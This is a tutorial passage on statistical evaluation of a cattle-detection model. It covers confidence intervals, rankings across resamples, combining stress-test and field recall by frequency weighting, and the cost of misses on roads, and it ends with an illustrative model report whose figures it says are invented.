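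For a simple proportion such as recall at a fixed threshold, a formula can replace resampling if the cases are independent. André and colleagues found that one such formula, the Wilson interval, worked well even with ten cases. In the earlier test, the detector found 71 of 100 cows on new backgrounds, which gives a Wilson interval of 61% to 79% if no cow or background appears twice. *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) reports Wilson intervals for precision and recall, with each apple or detection as a separate trial. These intervals are probably too narrow, because apples in one photograph share the same light and leaves.

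Intervals can also rest on a poor assumption. Zlotnikov and colleagues assume that the standard deviation of a measure is no larger than its mean. This gives them margins of at most 4.6% for rotated objects and 3.0% for shrunken ones, which they call conservative. But if each image has one object under test and the detector misses one in ten, the mean number of misses is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the margin for misses should be about three times as wide. The average increase in misses after each edit is still larger than this wider margin, but a smaller difference between two detectors might not be.

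Detector rankings need to be checked separately from scores. *Optimal Correction Cost for Object Detection Evaluation* (2022) drew 100 random samples, each containing 30% of COCO's validation photographs, and found that the mAP distributions of different detectors overlapped. It concluded that their ranking could change by chance. The overlap may overstate how easily the ranking changes. Scores vary about 1.8 times as much across samples of that size as they would across samples as large as the full set, and if every detector is tested on the same hard photographs, their scores rise and fall together. Counting how many of the 100 samples reverse the order of two detectors would be more informative.

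### Stress-test scores and field scores

A stress test is built to provoke or isolate failures, regardless of how often its conditions occur. Suppose the tester with the 4,000 composites also labels a random sample of frames from 20 farms, and the detector finds 84% of the cows in the sample's usual scenes. Averaging this with the 71% on composites gives 77.5%, but that is the expected recall on farms only if half of all cows stand in unusual scenes and recall on the composites matches recall in real unusual scenes.

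Such an average can also favour the wrong detector. A second detector that finds 76% of cows in usual scenes and 81% on composites averages 78.5%, one point higher, although it finds fewer cows in usual scenes, which make up nearly all the frames a farm records. The tester could also raise or lower both averages by making the composites easier or harder.

Weighting by frequency avoids this, as long as the report gives the assumptions. If a share $w$ of the cows that pass the cameras are in unusual scenes, then

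$$\text{expected recall} = (1 - w) \times \text{recall in usual scenes} + w \times \text{recall in unusual scenes}$$

If $w$ is 2% and recall in unusual scenes equals the 71% measured on composites, the expected recall is 0.98 × 84% + 0.02 × 71%, or 83.7%. Both assumptions are uncertain. The detector found 92% of the cows in the original photographs but only 84% of those in usual scenes on the farms, so the farm cows are evidently harder to detect, and recall in real unusual scenes could be well below 71%. The table gives the expected recall for other values of both.

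| Share of cows in unusual scenes | Recall there 71% | Recall there 50% | Recall there 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 83.7% | 83.3% | 82.7% |
| 10% | 82.7% | 80.6% | 77.6% |
| 30% | 80.1% | 73.8% | 64.8% |

If 2% of a farm's scenes are unusual, even very poor recall in them barely changes overall recall, and the 5.7-point margin on the composites changes it by only 0.1 points. The farm would then get a better estimate of overall recall by labeling more ordinary frames. If 30% are unusual, recall in those scenes matters a great deal, and the farm should measure it directly.

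Overall recall counts every miss equally. Suppose the unusual scenes are roads, where a missed cow may cause a crash, and a third detector finds 82% of cows in usual scenes and 90% in unusual ones, with a similar number of false alarms. Out of 10,000 cows, 200 of them on roads, the two detectors miss:

| | First detector | Third detector |
|---|---|---|
| In usual scenes, out of 9,800 | 1,568 | 1,764 |
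| On roads, out of 200 | 58 | 20 |
| Expected recall | 83.7% | 82.2% |

The third detector has the lower expected recall. It misses 196 more cows in usual scenes and 38 fewer on roads, so it is the better choice if a miss on a road is more than about five times as bad as a miss elsewhere. If only 0.5% of cows were on roads, a miss there would have to be more than about 21 times as bad. A farm worried about crashes would probably choose it in either case.

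That decision depends almost entirely on the difference between 71% and 90% on roads, which comes from composites. The composites hardly affected the estimate of overall recall, but they matter here, so the farm should check both detectors on real examples of cows on roads before buying one.

### A model report

The report below uses the figures from the example. The interval for the farms, the false alarms and the AP values are also invented.

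> This detector counts cattle from fixed cameras, by day and in infrared. It was trained on COCO and footage from 30 farms, none of which supplied test images. Any overlap between the test images and its pretraining data is unknown. At a threshold of 0.5, fixed before testing, it found 84% of cows in usual scenes at 20 other farms (95% interval 78–90%, resampling farms), with 12 false alarms per 1,000 frames. The stress test used cows cut out of photographs, and viewers rejected 30 of the 230 as unrecognizable. The detector found 92% of the other 200 in their original photographs, 89% when they were pasted back into those photographs, and 71% when they were pasted onto 20 unfamiliar backgrounds (65–77%, resampling cows and backgrounds), with 5 false alarms per 100 composites. AP in the three conditions was 0.90, 0.87 and 0.68, respectively. Mismatched light may explain part of the drop on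 unfamiliar backgrounds. If 2% of cows on farms stand in unfamiliar scenes and the detector finds 71% of them, its expected overall recall is 83.7%. Nobody has checked either assumption. The appendix gives results by background and shows 20 randomly chosen misses.
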